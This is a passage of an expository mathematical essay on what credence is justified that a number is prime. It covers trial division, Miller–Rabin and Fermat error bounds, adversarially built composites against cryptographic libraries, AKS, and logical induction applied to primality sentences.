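| 3 | n^0.33 | 0.594 | 0.591 |
| 2.5 | n^0.40 | 0.712 | 0.712 |
| 2.25 | n^0.44 | 0.792 | 0.818 |
| 2 | n^0.50 | 0.891 | 1 |
| 1.5 | n^0.67 | 1.187 | 1 |

The multipliers are fine for most of the way. They give a credence that is at most 1% too high, near u = 2.76, and they fall seriously short only once z passes about n^0.4. For smaller bounds the error practically vanishes, because ω(u) settles down to the constant value e^−γ, about 0.5615, that Mertens' formula implies. By Weingartner's figures the difference between the two is 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ at u = 6 and 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ at u = 10. (The small wobbles of ω matter elsewhere. They are the source of Maier's irregular intervals in the previous section, and the 11% shortage there is the gap between 0.89 and 1.)

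Buchstab's result is a limit for large n, and 17077 isn't very large. After the primes up to 29 it gives 61%, which is further from the actual 63.9% than the plain multipliers were. A lemma in *Practical numbers and the distribution of divisors* (2014) suggests a better recipe, since it counts the survivors with the exact product in place of Mertens' approximation. The credence is then the one from the multipliers divided by e^γ × ω(u). For 17077 this gives:

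- 64.4% after 29 (the actual share is 63.9%);
- 78.9% after 61 (78.0%);
- 90.9% after 97 (89.4%);
- 97.7% after 113 (97.1%).

After 127 it gives 1.006, which a reasoner should round down to 1.

Few people would do this calculation at a bus stop. It does tell the ones using the multipliers when to distrust them.

### An exact count from 1,000 to 20,000

The ladder covered only one number, but a credence should be tested on many. Of the 3,000 integers between 1,000 and 20,000 with no prime factor below 30, 2,094 (69.8%) are prime. The other 906 are products of two primes, because the smallest product of three primes above 30 is 31³ = 29,791.

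The ten checks multiply the density by 6.33. The resulting credence averages 70.3% over the whole range, and the rule is well calibrated overall. Errors could still cancel in that average, so the same comparison is repeated below for four parts of the range.

| Range | Survivors | Primes among them | Share | Credence from the multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 151 | 135 | 89.4% | 86.9% |
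| 2,000 to 5,000 | 469 | 366 | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 794 | 560 | 70.5% | 71.2% |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | 1,586 | 1,033 | 65.1% | 66.0% |

The rule is 2.5 points too low in the first row, where 29 is close to the square root of the numbers. The smallest composite survivor above 1,000 is 31 × 37 = 1,147, so every survivor between 1,000 and 1,147 is prime, but the rule gives those numbers a probability of only about 90%. The rule is slightly too high in the last two rows, partly because of the 1% overshoot just described and partly because 1/ln n slightly overstates the number of primes at this size.

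Suppose a forecaster tries the ten primes up to 29, answers 0 if any of them divides the number, and otherwise uses the multipliers. This forecaster's Brier score over this range is about 0.033, a large improvement on the bare density's 0.098.

### Large numbers, where no one can finish the checks

Credences based on small divisors have little practical use for 17077, since 31 divisions settle whether it is prime. For a number of 1,024 binary digits, the size of the primes in many cryptographic keys, checking every prime up to the square root would take too long to finish, so a reasoner can use the credence from small divisors instead.

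Near 2¹⁰²⁴ about one integer in 710 is prime. Ruling out divisibility by the 6,542 primes below 65,536 raises that to about one in 36. The multipliers are almost exact here, since u is 64. A program looking for a prime can do these divisions quickly and run a slower test, such as the randomised Miller–Rabin test, only on the integers that remain. It then needs about 36 of the slower tests on average, instead of the 710 it would need if it tested random integers. *Divisibility, Smoothness and Cryptographic Applications* (2008) describes rough numbers as "approximations" to primes, and notes that Joye, Paillier and Vaudenay use them as candidates when generating keys.

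A reasoner can also rule out small divisors without trying any of them. Grantham and Granville (2023), in *Fibonacci primes, primes of the form $2^n-k$ and beyond*, apply the rule to Mersenne numbers, which have the form 2ᵖ − 1 with p prime. Every prime factor of such a number leaves remainder 1 on division by p, so it is larger than p. This rules out all primes up to p, so the credence should be about 1.781 × ln p / ln(2ᵖ − 1). For 2⁶⁷ − 1, which Mersenne believed to be prime, that is 16%, compared with 2.2% from the bare density.

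For exponents up to 50 million, the bare density predicts four or five Mersenne primes, the adjusted credence predicts 45.5, and the actual number is 47. The adjusted credence also fits well at other bounds. For exponents up to a million, it predicts 35.5, and 33 have been found.

The multipliers stop at p, although the condition on remainders also rules out nearly all the primes above p, each of which has a multiplier. Including all of these up to the square root would give every large Mersenne number a credence of about 0.89, but only 47 of the three million prime exponents below 50 million give a prime. Grantham and Granville concede that there is "no obvious reason" to stop at p, but defend the choice because it matches the data well.

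A plausible reason is that a Mersenne number 2ᵖ − 1 isn't a typical integer. Its only possible prime factors are those that leave remainder 1 on division by p, which is about one prime in p. Each such prime q divides it with a chance of about p/q, which is p times the usual 1/q. Among primes above p, this higher chance makes up for the exclusion of the rest. No prime below p leaves remainder 1, so those exclusions count in full. Multiplying the credence by q/(q − 1) for each excluded prime q is only right if the reasoner has no information about which other divisors have become more likely.

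In some families of numbers, the credence should drop to 0. John Selfridge showed that for every n, at least one of the primes 3, 5, 7, 13, 19, 37 and 73 divides 2ⁿ + 78557. From density alone, one would expect infinitely many primes in this sequence. A reasoner who knows Selfridge's result should give every member a credence of 0, including those too large to write down.

### Checks that can miss a divisor

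So far every division has been correct. People make mistakes in mental arithmetic, and a reasoner who has "checked 7" may have missed that 7 divides the number. Suppose a check for p misses a true divisor with probability m, and never reports a divisor that isn't there. A prime still passes every time. A random integer now passes if p doesn't divide it, with probability 1 − 1/p, or if p divides it and the check misses this, with probability m/p. The total is 1 − (1 − m)/p, and the multiplier becomes

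1/(1 − (1 − m)/p).

When the miss rate m is 0, the multiplier is p/(p − 1) again. When m = 1, it is 1, because the check never finds anything. For p = 7 and a miss rate of 20%, it is 1.129, compared with 1.167 for a perfect check.

Small errors add up over a series of checks. If the check for each of the ten primes up to 29 independently misses a divisor one time in ten, the credence for 17077 after passing all of them is 52%, well below the 65% that perfect checks would justify. Most of the loss comes from the smallest primes, since missing a factor of 2 or 3 lets through the most composites. These primes are also the easiest to check, because the last digit shows divisibility by 2 and 5, and the sum of the digits shows divisibility by 3. If these three checks are perfect and the other seven still miss 10% of divisors, the credence rises to 61.5%.

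Repeating a check helps only if the second attempt can catch a factor the first one missed. If each test for divisibility by 7 has a 10% miss rate, two independent tests together miss 1% of the time, and the multiplier rises from 1.148 to 1.165. A reasoner who would repeat any slip learns nothing from the second test, so the multiplier should stay at 1.148.

If the checks are unreliable, passing all 31 checks for prime divisors up to the square root no longer proves that 17077 is prime. A composite with a single prime factor up to its square root passes every check with probability m.

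If false alarms are possible as well, a reported divisor is no longer fatal. Let f be the probability that the check reports p as a divisor when it isn't one. A prime fails with probability f, and a random integer fails with probability f(1 − 1/p) + (1 − m)/p, so a failure multiplies the credence by

f / (f(1 − 1/p) + (1 − m)/p).

A reasoner who has correctly ruled out 2, 3 and 5 as divisors of 17077 has a credence of 38.5% that it is prime. Suppose the reasoner then checks whether 7 divides it, using a check with a 10% miss rate and a 2% false-alarm rate. If the check wrongly reports that 7 divides the number, the credence should fall to 5.3%. The obvious next step is to repeat the division, which takes much less computation than trying the remaining primes.

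## What credence does passing a randomised primality test justify?

Each extra prime in trial division raises the credence by a smaller factor than the one before. For a random 1,024-bit integer, ruling out prime factors below 65,536 brings the credence to one in 36, and ruling out all 203 million primes below 2³² would raise it only to about one in 18. Randomised tests check for a different sign of compositeness, which usually shows up even when all the factors are large.

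### The Fermat test

Fermat's little theorem says that if n is prime and a is any whole number from 1 to n − 1, then aⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. To test n, we choose such an a, called the *base*, and compute the remainder. A remainder other than 1 proves that n is composite, though it may not reveal a factor.

The number 341 is 11 × 31. Base 3 shows that it is composite, because 3³⁴⁰ leaves remainder 56 when divided by 341, and if 341 were prime the remainder would be 1. Base 2 does not show this, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024 = 3 × 341 + 1 leaves remainder 1, and so does 2³⁴⁰ = (2¹⁰)³⁴. Of the 340 possible bases, 100 let 341 pass, so a random base fails to show that it is composite about 29% of the time.

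We can find the remainder when 2³⁴⁰ is divided by 341 without writing out all 103 digits of 2³⁴⁰. Squaring repeatedly and keeping only the remainder gives 2, 4, 16, 256, 64, 4 and 16 for the exponents 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. Because 85 = 64 + 16 + 4 + 1, 2⁸⁵ has the same remainder as 16 × 64 × 16 × 2, which is 32. Squaring twice more gives a remainder of 1 for 2³⁴⁰.

Some composites, the *Carmichael numbers*, pass the Fermat test for every base that shares no factor with them. There are infinitely many, and the smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. When all the prime factors of a Carmichael number are large, nearly every base lets it pass, so repeating the test is almost useless.

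### The Miller–Rabin test

The Miller–Rabin test also checks the remainders that are squared to reach 1. If n is prime, the only remainders that give 1 when squared are 1 and n − 1, because x² − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1) and a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors.

Each round writes n − 1 as 2ˢd, where d is odd. It computes the remainder of aᵈ when divided by n, then squares it up to s − 1 times, taking the remainder each time. The number passes the round if the first remainder is 1 or any remainder is n − 1, which is always the case when n is prime.

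For 341, n − 1 = 4 × 85, and base 2 gives 32 as the first remainder. Squaring 32 gives 1,024, which leaves remainder 1. But 32 is neither 1 nor 340, so 341 can't be prime, and it now fails the test with base 2. The calculation also gives the factors, because 341 divides 31 × 33, and the greatest common divisors of 341 with 31 and 33 are 31 and 11. 341 still passes with base 4, since 4⁸⁵ leaves remainder 1. It passes with 50 of the 340 bases in all.

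Michael Rabin and Louis Monier independently proved that every odd composite n except 9 passes the test for at most a quarter of the bases that share no factor with n. The probability that a composite passes is therefore at most 1/4 for one round with a random base, and at most 1/4ᵗ for t rounds with independent random bases.

Some composites nearly reach that limit. *The Generation of Random Numbers That Are Probably Prime* (Beauchemin, Brassard and colleagues, 1988) gives the example of 79,003 = 199 × 397, which passes a round 24.8% of the time. Most composites pass far less often. If n is the product of two different primes p and q, the number of bases for which n passes the Fermat test is the square of the greatest common divisor of p − 1 and q − 1, and n passes Miller–Rabin for at most half of those. For 199 and 397 that divisor is 198, as large as it could be. For the licence plate,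 7614829 = 271 × 28099, it is only 18, so the number passes for 162 bases out of 7.6 million, and one round would fail to detect that it is composite about once in 47,000 tries.

### The error bound is not the chance of being composite

1/4 is the probability that a composite passes. A bettor wants the probability that a number that passed is composite, which also depends on how common primes are among the numbers tested.

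Suppose a program tests a million random 1,024-bit integers once each, and every composite passes with probability exactly 1/4. About 1,408 of the integers are prime, and all of them pass. About 249,600 composites also pass. Only 0.56% of the numbers that pass are prime, although the test is wrong on just a quarter of its inputs.

In general, one pass multiplies the odds that a number is prime by at least 4. The table gives the credence justified by this worst-case bound alone, first for a random 1,024-bit integer and then for one that has no prime factor below 65,536.

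| Rounds passed | Starting from 1 in 710 | Starting from 1 in 36 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 0.56% | 10.3% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 31% |
| 5 | 59% | 96.7% |
| 10 | 99.93% | 99.997% |

*Lectures notes on number theory for computer science* (2026) derives a simpler formula from Bayes' theorem: the probability that n is composite after t passes is at most (ln n − 1)/4ᵗ. For 1,024 bits this bound is above 1, and so useless, until the fifth round. At five rounds it gives 69%, compared with 41% from the full calculation, because the formula's total omits the composites that pass.

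Beauchemin and colleagues described this confusion in 1988. They cited a popular belief that a program which draws random numbers until one passes t rounds will return a composite with probability below 1/4ᵗ. Their example was Donald Knuth's remark that if 25 rounds were used to certify each of a billion primes, the expected number of mistakes would be less than one millionth. They thought the remark was true but the obvious argument for it was fallacious. If every composite passed each round with probability exactly 1/4, the expected number of mistakes among 1,024-bit numbers would be about 350 times what that argument gives.

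The error grows as the numbers get longer, since primes become rarer while 1/4ᵗ stays the same. Einsele and Paterson explain this in *Average Case Error Estimates of the Strong Lucas Test* (2023) for a related test with a limit of 4/15 per round. If most composites came close to the limit, a long enough number that passed would almost certainly be composite. With ten rounds of Miller–Rabin, the credence that it was prime would fall to a half at about 455,000 digits.

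### Why one round is nearly enough for a random number

Few composites come close to the limit, so the worst-case table badly underrates the test for random numbers. Damgård, Landrock and Pomerance (1993), in *Average case error estimates for the strong probable prime test*, analysed the program that draws random odd k-bit numbers until one passes. Its chance of returning a composite is the same as the chance that a random odd k-bit number is composite, given that it passed. For one round, they proved that this is less than

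k² × 4^(2 − √k).

For k = 1,024, √k is 32, so the bound is 2²⁰ × 2⁻⁶⁰ = 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. A single pass therefore raises the credence that the number is prime from 0.14% to at least 1 − 2⁻⁴⁰.

The formula gives a much weaker bound for shorter numbers. At 256 bits the bound is one in 4,096, and at 64 bits it is 1, which is no bound at all. The formula is also loose. At 500 bits it gives about 2⁻²³, but Damgård and colleagues proved a bound of 2⁻⁵⁶ by a more detailed calculation.

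Lichtman and Pomerance (2016), in *Improved error bounds for the Fermat primality test on random inputs*, calculated exactly what fraction of passes on the Fermat test come from composites, over all odd numbers up to 2³⁶ and all bases. The fraction is 1.5% between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵, which includes the number 17077 from the previous section, and about one in 144,000 between 2³⁵ and 2³⁶. They also proved that Miller–Rabin at least halves the number of passes from composites up to any given size. So a reasoner who knows only that 17077 is odd should raise their credence that it is prime from 20.5% to about 98.5% after it passes one Fermat test, which takes about 14 squarings. Passing trial division by every prime up to 113 justified about 97%.

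The popular belief reaches the right conclusion for random odd numbers. Burthe (1996), in *Further investigations with the strong probable prime test*, completed a proof that a random odd number of a given length that passes t rounds is composite with probability at most 1/4ᵗ, for every length from 2 bits upwards and every number of rounds. The proof uses the fact that typical composites rarely pass, which the simple argument ignores.

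Further rounds on the same random number reduce the error less than the first round does on average. As Beauchemin and colleagues point out, a composite that has passed once is probably one of the rare kinds that pass often, so multiplying the average pass rate by itself would understate the error. Any composite still has at most a 1/4 chance of passing each later round. Damgård and colleagues' bounds allow for this, and they put the probability that a 1,024-bit number that passes is composite at no more than about 2⁻⁷⁰ after two rounds and 2⁻⁸⁹ after three.

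Beauchemin and colleagues found a reason to expect the test to be this good. Suppose n is an odd composite and not a power of a prime. Every base that passes the Fermat test but fails Miller–Rabin yields a factor of n, as base 2 did for 341, and there are at least as many such bases as bases that pass Miller–Rabin. A composite that often passes the test is therefore easy to factor. If every composite passed a quarter of the time, factoring large numbers would be easy and much cryptography would be insecure.

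### When someone else chose the number

All the average-case figures assume that the number is random. Someone who wants a composite to pass can go straight to the rare exceptions. One recipe is to find an odd x for which 2x + 1 and 4x + 1 are both prime and multiply them together. The product passes Miller–Rabin about a quarter of the time, which is as often as any composite can. (With x = 99, this gives 79,003.)

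This matters in practice because programs often receive primes from untrusted servers. In *Prime and Prejudice* (2018), Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues tested widely used cryptographic software against composites built to pass its primality tests. OpenSSL, the most widely used of these libraries, based its number of rounds on average-case bounds, so it ran only two rounds on a 2,048-bit number. The documented failure rate was below 2⁻⁸⁰, but composites made by the recipe above passed with probability 1/16.

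Other libraries did worse because an attacker could predict their bases. François Arnault had shown how to construct a composite that passes for every prime base in a given list. Some programs drew their bases from a fixed list of small primes, so Albrecht and colleagues built composites that passed however many rounds the user asked for. GNU GMP used a random-number generator but started it in the same state every time, so the bases depended only on the number being tested. A specially built 1,024-bit composite passed all 15 rounds, the recommended minimum.

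Once the tester picks bases that the other party can't predict, the worst-case bound holds again for every composite, whoever made it. Getting the error below 2⁻⁸⁰ then takes 40 rounds, compared with three for a random 1,024-bit number. Massimo and Paterson, in *A Performant, Misuse-Resistant API for Primality Testing*, later designed a test whose guarantee covers all inputs, so that the programmer doesn't have to work out which case applies.

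A credence has to account for both possibilities. Suppose a reasoner gives a 1% chance that an attacker made a 2,048-bit number using the recipe above, and is otherwise sure that it is prime. Passing two rounds with random bases reduces the 1% to 0.063%, about one in 1,600. That is far higher than 2⁻⁸⁰, and almost all of the remaining doubt is about the number's source. If the attacker knows the bases in advance, the probability stays at 1% after any number of rounds.

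If a reasoner has no idea where the number came from, the test can't supply a starting credence. Beauchemin and colleagues say that such a person is "at a complete loss" for an error probability, and can say at most that the number is prime unless an event with probability at most 1/4ᵗ has occurred, where t is the number of rounds passed. But anyone who has to bet must start somewhere, and passing 40 rounds with random bases multiplies the odds that the number is prime by at least 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴. Two people who start at 50% and at one in a billion would then both be within a trillionth of certainty.

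The program running the test may also have a bug. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that it answers "prime" to everything. For a random 1,024-bit integer, the credence after a pass is then about 99.93%. Composites of this size outnumber primes by about 709 to 1, so the probability that a number that passed is composite is about 709 in a million. Running the program on a few known composites would remove most of the doubt about this bug.

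Many mathematical packages use the Baillie–PSW test, which combines a Miller–Rabin round in base 2 with a Lucas test. A search has ruled out any composite below 2⁶⁴ that passes both, so for numbers of that size passing is as good as a proof. Nobody has proved an error rate for larger numbers, and Pomerance has given a heuristic argument that infinitely many composites pass. The credence for a larger number that passes should still be very high, because many people have looked for a composite that passes and none has found one.

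### What each level of confidence costs

The natural unit of work is a modular multiplication, which means multiplying two numbers as long as n and keeping the remainder on division by n. One Miller–Rabin round on a k-bit number takes about k modular squarings and a smaller number of other modular multiplications, or roughly a thousand for 1,024 bits. Dividing by the 6,542 primes below 65,536 takes about as much work as 200 modular multiplications, since dividing by a small prime takes a single pass along the number.

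Miller's original test, from the 1970s, used no randomness. PrimePages' *Miller's test* gives the modern version, in which a number n is certain to be prime if it passes for every base up to 2(ln n)² and the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. The November 2026 proof covers only the ordinary Riemann hypothesis, so the test still depends on an assumption. For a 1,024-bit number, it needs about a million bases.

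*PRIMES is in P* (Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena, 2002) removed both the assumption and the randomness. Its algorithm, AKS, always gives the right answer in a time that grows only as a power of the number of digits, so a reasoner with that much time need never be unsure whether a number is prime.

AKS starts from a version of Fermat's theorem for polynomials. If n is prime, every coefficient of (X + 1)ⁿ apart from the first and last is a multiple of n. For example, (X + 1)⁵ has the coefficients 1, 5, 10, 10, 5, 1. If n is composite, at least one of these middle coefficients is not a multiple of n, such as the 6 in 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 for n = 4. Checking every coefficient is infeasible for a 1,024-bit number, which would have about 10³⁰⁸ of them. AKS therefore treats Xʳ as equal to 1 for a suitable small r, which leaves only r coefficients. Some composites pass this shorter check, so the algorithm repeats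 it with X + 2, X + 3 and so on. Agrawal and colleagues proved that any number that passes enough of these checks must be a prime or a power of a prime, and the algorithm looks for powers at the start.

The journal version of Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena's *PRIMES is in P* (2004) proves a running time of about (log n)^7.5 and reports that Hendrik Lenstra and Pomerance had a variant taking about (log n)⁶. A Miller–Rabin round takes about (log n)² with fast multiplication. The table compares the running times for a random 1,024-bit integer.

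| Computation | Modular multiplications | Chance of being composite after passing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.86% |
| Division by primes below 65,536 | about 200 | 97.2% |
| The same, then one Miller–Rabin round | about 1,200 | under 1 in 10¹² |
| The same, then three rounds | about 3,300 | under 1 in 10²⁶ |
| AKS | over 10¹⁵ | 0 |

At this size, AKS requires an r above a million and tests about a million values of a, each of which takes about a thousand squarings of a polynomial with r coefficients. A computer that does a million modular multiplications a second would finish a Miller–Rabin round in about a thousandth of a second and AKS in more than 35 years.

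## What does logical induction require of credences about primes?

Coherence failed as a standard for the licence-plate bettor because a bookie who does 58 divisions can take the bettor's money. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) keeps the bookie but limits the bookie's computing time. It considers a reasoner who revises its credences each day, and requires only that no bookie working in polynomial time can win an unlimited amount from the reasoner. A shorter paper on the same framework, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), describes this as a weakening of the "no Dutch book" rule, which forbids sure losses to a bookie.

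AKS also runs in polynomial time, so what the theory implies about a prime depends mostly on how long the number is compared with the time the bookies have.

### Prices, proofs and traders

On day n the reasoner posts a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence of a formal language, and that price is the reasoner's credence in the sentence. A price of 0.30 for "17077 is prime" means anyone can buy a share from the reasoner, or sell it one, for 30 cents. The share pays $1 if 17077 is prime and nothing if it isn't. The reasoner can change any price on any later day.

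A *deductive process* produces a growing list of proved sentences. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters.

The bookies are *traders*, which are programs that place orders each day. On day n, a trader can run for time polynomial in n. It then names some sentences and, for each one, gives the number of shares to buy or sell as a function of all the prices up to that day. The time limit is polynomial in n, not in its number of digits, so a trader allowed n² steps has 100 steps on day 10 and a million on day 1,000.

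Traders' orders must vary continuously with the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues require this because of sentences such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and a share is worth $1, so traders would buy. At 50 cents or more it is false, so they would sell. If they could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would balance their orders. A trader whose orders vary continuously, and who buys at one price and sells at another, must do neither at some price in between, and the reasoner can post that price.

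Traders often hold shares in sentences that nobody has proved or refuted yet. Their holdings are therefore valued under every labelling of sentences as true or false that is consistent, by propositional logic, with the sentences proved so far. A trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over all days and all labellings, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is stuck at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 20, the trader could have lost at most $10 before then, and its net worth grows by 50 cents every day afterwards, so it exploits the market.

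A *logical inductor* is a market that no polynomial-time trader exploits. This rules out only unlimited losses, so a trader can still take a million dollars from the market as long as the trader's total winnings are bounded.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet this standard for every deductive process. Each day, their algorithm adds one more trader from a list of all polynomial-time traders. It caps how much each trader can lose and merges them into a single trader, giving each one half the weight of the one before it on the list. It then searches for prices at which the merged trader can gain almost nothing, however the sentences are labelled true or false. The price of each sentence eventually settles, and the final prices are coherent, which no bounded reasoner can achieve on the first day.

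### Patterns that a trader can compute

One result that follows from the criterion is what Garrabrant and colleagues call *provability induction*. It applies to any *efficiently computable* sequence of sentences, meaning that a program can write down the n-th sentence in time polynomial in n. If every sentence in the sequence is provable, the price of the n-th sentence on day n approaches 1, even if its proof is far too long to have appeared by then. If every sentence is refutable, the price approaches 0.

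To see why, suppose the price on day n kept dropping below 95 cents. A trader could buy one share at the first drop, wait for the proof, collect $1, and buy again at the next drop. It never has more than 95 cents at risk and gains at least 5 cents a round, so over infinitely many rounds it exploits the market. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the reasoner to G. H. Hardy, who could start to believe Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough earlier ones.

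If a program can compute the final prices of the sentences in polynomial time, then for large n the price of the n-th sentence also stays close to its final value from day n onwards.

### Sentences that look random

Provability induction doesn't help when no trader can compute which sentences are true. The standard example uses the Ackermann function, Ack(n, n), which grows so fast that its value at n = 4 is already far too large to write out in digits. The n-th sentence is "the digit of π in position Ack(n, n) is a 7". A program can write this sentence down at once, and it can be proved or disproved in arithmetic, but nobody knows a fast way to find the answer, so the sensible credence is 10%.

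To state this exactly, Garrabrant and colleagues define a *divergent weighting* as a sequence of weights w₁, w₂, … between 0 and 1 whose sum is infinite. If all the weights are 0 or 1, the weighting simply picks out infinitely many of the sentences. Let T(i) be 1 if the i-th sentence is provable and 0 if it is refutable. The sequence is *pseudorandom* with frequency p over a set of weightings if, for every weighting in the set,

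(w₁T(1) + … + wₙT(n)) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) → p as n grows.

In other words, no allowed way of selecting sentences from the sequence picks out ones that are true more or less often than the sequence as a whole. The definition depends on which weightings are allowed. Here, they are the ones that a polynomial-time program can write as continuous functions of past and present prices, which is also how traders write their orders.

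The theorem is that if an efficiently computable sequence of sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p over this set, then the price of the n-th sentence on day n approaches p. So the price of "the digit is a 7" approaches 10% if the digits of π at these positions are unpredictable to such programs, which nobody has proved.

The proof again builds a trader. Suppose the price kept dropping to 7 cents and the trader bought each time. Its purchases are a weighting of the allowed kind, so about 10% of its shares pay out. A thousand shares cost about $70 and return about $100. If the price kept rising above 10 cents, the trader would sell instead.

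The trader must also limit its risk, so it never holds more than one unsettled share at a time. It may have to wait an extremely long time between purchases, because settling a share means computing a digit of π at a position given by the Ackermann function. The proof still works, because the market runs forever and the criterion has no deadline.

A second theorem, *recurring unbiasedness*, doesn't need the sentences to look random. For any efficiently computable sequence of decidable sentences and any allowed weighting, the running weighted average of price minus truth value comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, and if it converges, it converges to 0. Giving weight only to the days when the price is near 80% yields ordinary calibration, meaning that if the share of true sentences on those days converges, it converges to about 80%. The theorem covers every allowed weighting, each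 of which acts as a reference class, so a reasoner can't hide a bias by mixing sentences it is sure of with sentences it is guessing at.

The theorem guarantees only that the average keeps returning to 0, because the average may swing forever. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence of sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in each block are all true if a particular remote digit of π is even and all false if it is odd. A reasoner who can't compute these digits should give every sentence 50%. But after a true block of a billion sentences, nearly all the sentences so far have been true, and after a later false block, nearly all have been false.

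A stronger version of the pseudorandomness theorem handles such cases. It uses only *patient* weightings, which put a bounded total weight between day n and some much later day f(n). If f(n) is late enough, a patient weighting can put only a little weight on each block, so its selections behave like separate coin tosses. This version also lets the frequency pᵢ vary from day to day. If the average of pᵢ − T(i) tends to 0 for every patient weighting, then the price of the n-th sentence on day n approaches pₙ.

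### An earlier test with a first digit

The idea that a reasoner who can't compute the answer should give a frequency goes back to a simpler test. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) considers the first digit of the numbers 3 ↑ⁿ 3. With one arrow the number is 3³ = 27. With two it is 3²⁷, about 7.6 trillion, and with three it is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes. What credence should a program give to "the first digit of 3 ↑ⁿ 3 is a 1"?

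The numbers 3 ↑ⁿ 3 are all powers of 3. By Benford's law, which is a theorem for powers of 3, the share of such powers that begin with the digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d), or about 30.1% for d = 1. A program passes the *Benford test* if the probability it gives to "3 ↑ⁿ 3 begins with 1" approaches this share as n grows. The test assumes that the sequence 3 ↑ⁿ 3 follows the same law, which is likely but unproved.

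A program could pass the test by having 30.1% written into it. The general version prevents this by requiring the program's probabilities to converge to the right value, p, on every *irreducible pattern*. In such a pattern, the frequency of true sentences among any m selected by a short, fast program is close to p. The permitted difference is a constant times the selecting program's length times √(log log m)/√m, about the deviation expected from m coin tosses. The later definition of pseudorandomness requires only that the frequency converge to p, at any rate.

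The algorithm that passes the general test bases a sentence's probability on a reference class. For each candidate probability, it searches for a short program that picks out a class containing the sentence, then for other programs that challenge this choice by picking out a part of the class with a different frequency. It settles on a simple class that has survived these challenges. Its weakness is that its credences aren't guaranteed to be coherent, even in the long run. For example, it might give two mutually exclusive statements probabilities that add up to more than 1. Logical inductors avoid this in the long run, because a trader could profit by selling shares in both statements.

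### "n is prime" on day n

None of these theorems is about primes. The derivation below uses them and the definition of exploitation, starting with the obvious sequence of sentences, one for each day: "1 is prime", "2 is prime", "3 is prime" and so on.

On day n a trader has time polynomial in n, which is enough to check whether n is prime, since trying every divisor up to √n takes at most √n divisions. On day 17077 this takes 130 divisions, or 31 if the trader tries only primes. A program can therefore write a sequence whose n-th sentence is "n is prime" when n is prime and "1 + 1 = 2" when it isn't. Every sentence in the sequence is a theorem, so by provability induction the prices approach 1. Another program can write "n is prime" when n is composite and "1 + 1 = 3" when it isn't. Every sentence in this second sequence is refutable, so the prices approach 0.

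Together these results show that the price of "n is prime" on day n approaches its truth value, not 1/ln n. A market that charged 1/ln n would sell shares for about 7 cents near day one million, and a trader could profit by buying only on prime days, when each share is certain to pay $1. The pseudorandomness theorem doesn't apply, because its allowed selections include the days when n is prime, and the sentence is true on all of them.

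The same holds for much longer numbers. If the number for day n has n digits, or n³ digits, AKS can determine whether it is prime in time polynomial in n. For example, the number made of n ones (11, 111 and so on) is prime for n = 2, 19, 23, 317 and 1,031, and for no other n up to 1,031. The density of primes around the 1,031-digit number is 0.042%. In the long run, though, the probability that a logical inductor assigns on day n to "the number made of n ones is prime" is close to 1 when the number is prime and close to 0 when it isn't.

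The theorems cover only sequences that a program can produce. Suppose someone rolls dice on day 1,000 to choose a 1,000-digit number. There are 9 × 10⁹⁹⁹ possibilities, and a trader can place orders on only a tiny fraction of them, so no theorem determines the credence that the chosen number is prime. This is also the case where 1/ln N is most clearly the right credence.

### Numbers too long to test

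A polynomial-time trader can test the day's number by a general method unless the number has more than polynomially many digits. The Fermat numbers, Fₙ = 2^(2ⁿ) + 1, are a natural example of numbers that long. The sentence "Fₙ is prime" is short, but Fₙ roughly doubles in length each time n goes up by one.

Pierre de Fermat conjectured in the seventeenth century that all Fermat numbers are prime. The first five, 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65537, are prime. Leonhard Euler showed in 1732 that 641 divides F₅, and mathematicians have since shown that every Fermat number from F₅ to F₃₂ is composite. According to PrimePages' *Fermat divisor*, F₃₃ became the smallest Fermat number of unknown status on 12 April 2001, when Alexander Kruppa found a factor of F₃₁. More than 25 years later, nobody knows whether F₃₃ is prime.

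Pépin's test, which dates from the nineteenth century, is a fast way to check whether Fₙ is prime. Fₙ is prime exactly when 3 raised to the power (Fₙ − 1)/2 leaves remainder Fₙ − 1 on division by Fₙ. Cook ran the test with a few lines of code and quickly confirmed that F₁ to F₄ are prime and F₅ to F₁₄ are not. But the test needs 2ⁿ − 1 squarings of numbers with 2ⁿ binary digits, so its running time is polynomial in the length of Fₙ but exponential in n. F₃₃ has 2,585,827,973 decimal digits, and testing it would take more than eight billion squarings of numbers that long.

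The density of primes near F₃₃ is about one in six billion. A reasoner can improve on that estimate without doing any division, as with the Mersenne numbers. Every prime factor of Fₙ leaves remainder 1 on division by 2ⁿ⁺², so F₃₃ has no prime factor below 2³⁵. By Mertens' formula, this raises the credence to about one in 138 million. Both probabilities roughly halve each time n increases by one. In 2017 Kent Boklan and John Conway put the chance that any further Fermat prime exists at less than one in a billion.

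If there are no more Fermat primes, every sentence "Fₙ is prime" from F₅ onwards is refutable, and by provability induction its price on day n approaches 0. A market satisfies the theorem whether it sets that price at the density 1/ln Fₙ, at exactly 0, or at 1/n, since all three approach 0. At n = 33, 1/n is 3%, about 180 million times the density. The theorems guarantee only that the difference between the price and the target approaches 0. They don't constrain the ratio, which is what matters to anyone setting odds when the target is this close to 0.

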